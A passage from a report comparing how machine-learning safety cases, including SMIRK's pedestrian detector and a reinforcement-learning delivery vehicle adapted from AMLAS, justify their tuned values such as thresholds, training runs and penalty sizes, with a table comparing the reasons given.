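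Paterson and colleagues also summarise a complete AMLAS safety case that Hawkins and others wrote for a wildfire alert system. That case is organised around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, which resemble SMIRK's missed pedestrians and ghost braking. They say the argument covers both hazards at every stage, but their summary includes no tuned values to compare with SMIRK's.

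### A vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle must succeed in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 timesteps in zones that could damage its cargo. The team based the 60% target on knowledge of the field and identified the 20-timestep limit in a hazard study.

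The safety case gives reasons for some of the training choices. It uses the learning method DDPG because it suits tasks with continuous inputs and actions. Each practice run lasts 500 timesteps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy supply would last, so that the vehicle can explore more situations. The plan was to start with 500 practice runs, based on "prior experience", and review the results before deciding whether to continue. Prior experience is a weak reason for the starting number, but the plan for revising it is sound.

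The penalties affect safety most directly. The vehicle receives a reward for moving closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The penalties exist because of the hazards, but Imrie and colleagues do not explain their sizes. A collision is penalized 100 times as heavily as a timestep in an unsafe zone, and they do not say whether damage to the vehicle and the risk to the people who recover it justify that ratio. They also do not give the value of the multiplier on the reward for progress, so a reader cannot tell whether a shortcut through an unsafe zone would increase the vehicle's total reward.

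The published formula also has the wrong sign. It subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. This is presumably a misprint, because the trained vehicle collided in only 7.6% of the internal tests, but an engineer who copied the formula would train a dangerous vehicle.

The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 internal trials, and the team treated this as meeting the 60% requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do at least that well almost half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60% would take roughly 626 successes. The team also compared the average time in unsafe zones, 15.9 timesteps, with the limit of 20, although that limit applies to each mission.

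The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate dropped to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 timesteps. The drop in success rate is weak evidence of a real problem, since a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would do that badly about a quarter of the time. The time in unsafe zones is more serious because even the average exceeds the limit for a single mission. Imrie and colleagues report both results as failures and advise the developers to revise their training and test plans. They do not try other penalties, so the example does not show how the developers would explain a change to a tuned value in the log.

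They contrast their method with a 2024 safety case for a small self-driving research car. That safety case drew on both AMLAS and SMIRK, but its team applied only three stages of AMLAS, to a reinforcement learning component that already existed.

### Reasons compared

| Tuned value or choice | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK: detection threshold of 0.448 | Gives 0.1% false positives per image on validation data | Safety requirement |
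| SMIRK: anomaly threshold of 0.004 | Rejects about as many images as there are outliers | Counting rule, with no limit on misses |
| SMIRK: anomaly check only beyond 10 m | Best balance among four distances | Comparison on validation data |
| SMIRK: default optimiser and loss function | The software proposes them | Convention |
| SMIRK: 10 epochs, batch size 8 | None in the paper | None stated |
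| Delivery vehicle: runs of up to 500 timesteps | Allows more exploration | Engineering argument |
| Delivery vehicle: 500 practice runs at first | Earlier projects | Experience |
| Delivery vehicle: penalties of 0.1 and 10 | Discourage two hazards | Requirements for their purpose, none stated for their size |

Only the detection threshold is linked numerically to a safety requirement, partly because developers can test every threshold on saved scores but must retrain the model for each number of epochs or penalty size they try.

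Even a small experiment would justify those values better than convention does. The SMIRK team could have logged the validation misses and false positives after each of the 10 epochs, which would have shown whether the detector was still improving when training stopped. The delivery vehicle's developers could have trained it with the unsafe-zone penalty at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, using several random seeds for each, and counted the missions that exceeded 20 timesteps.
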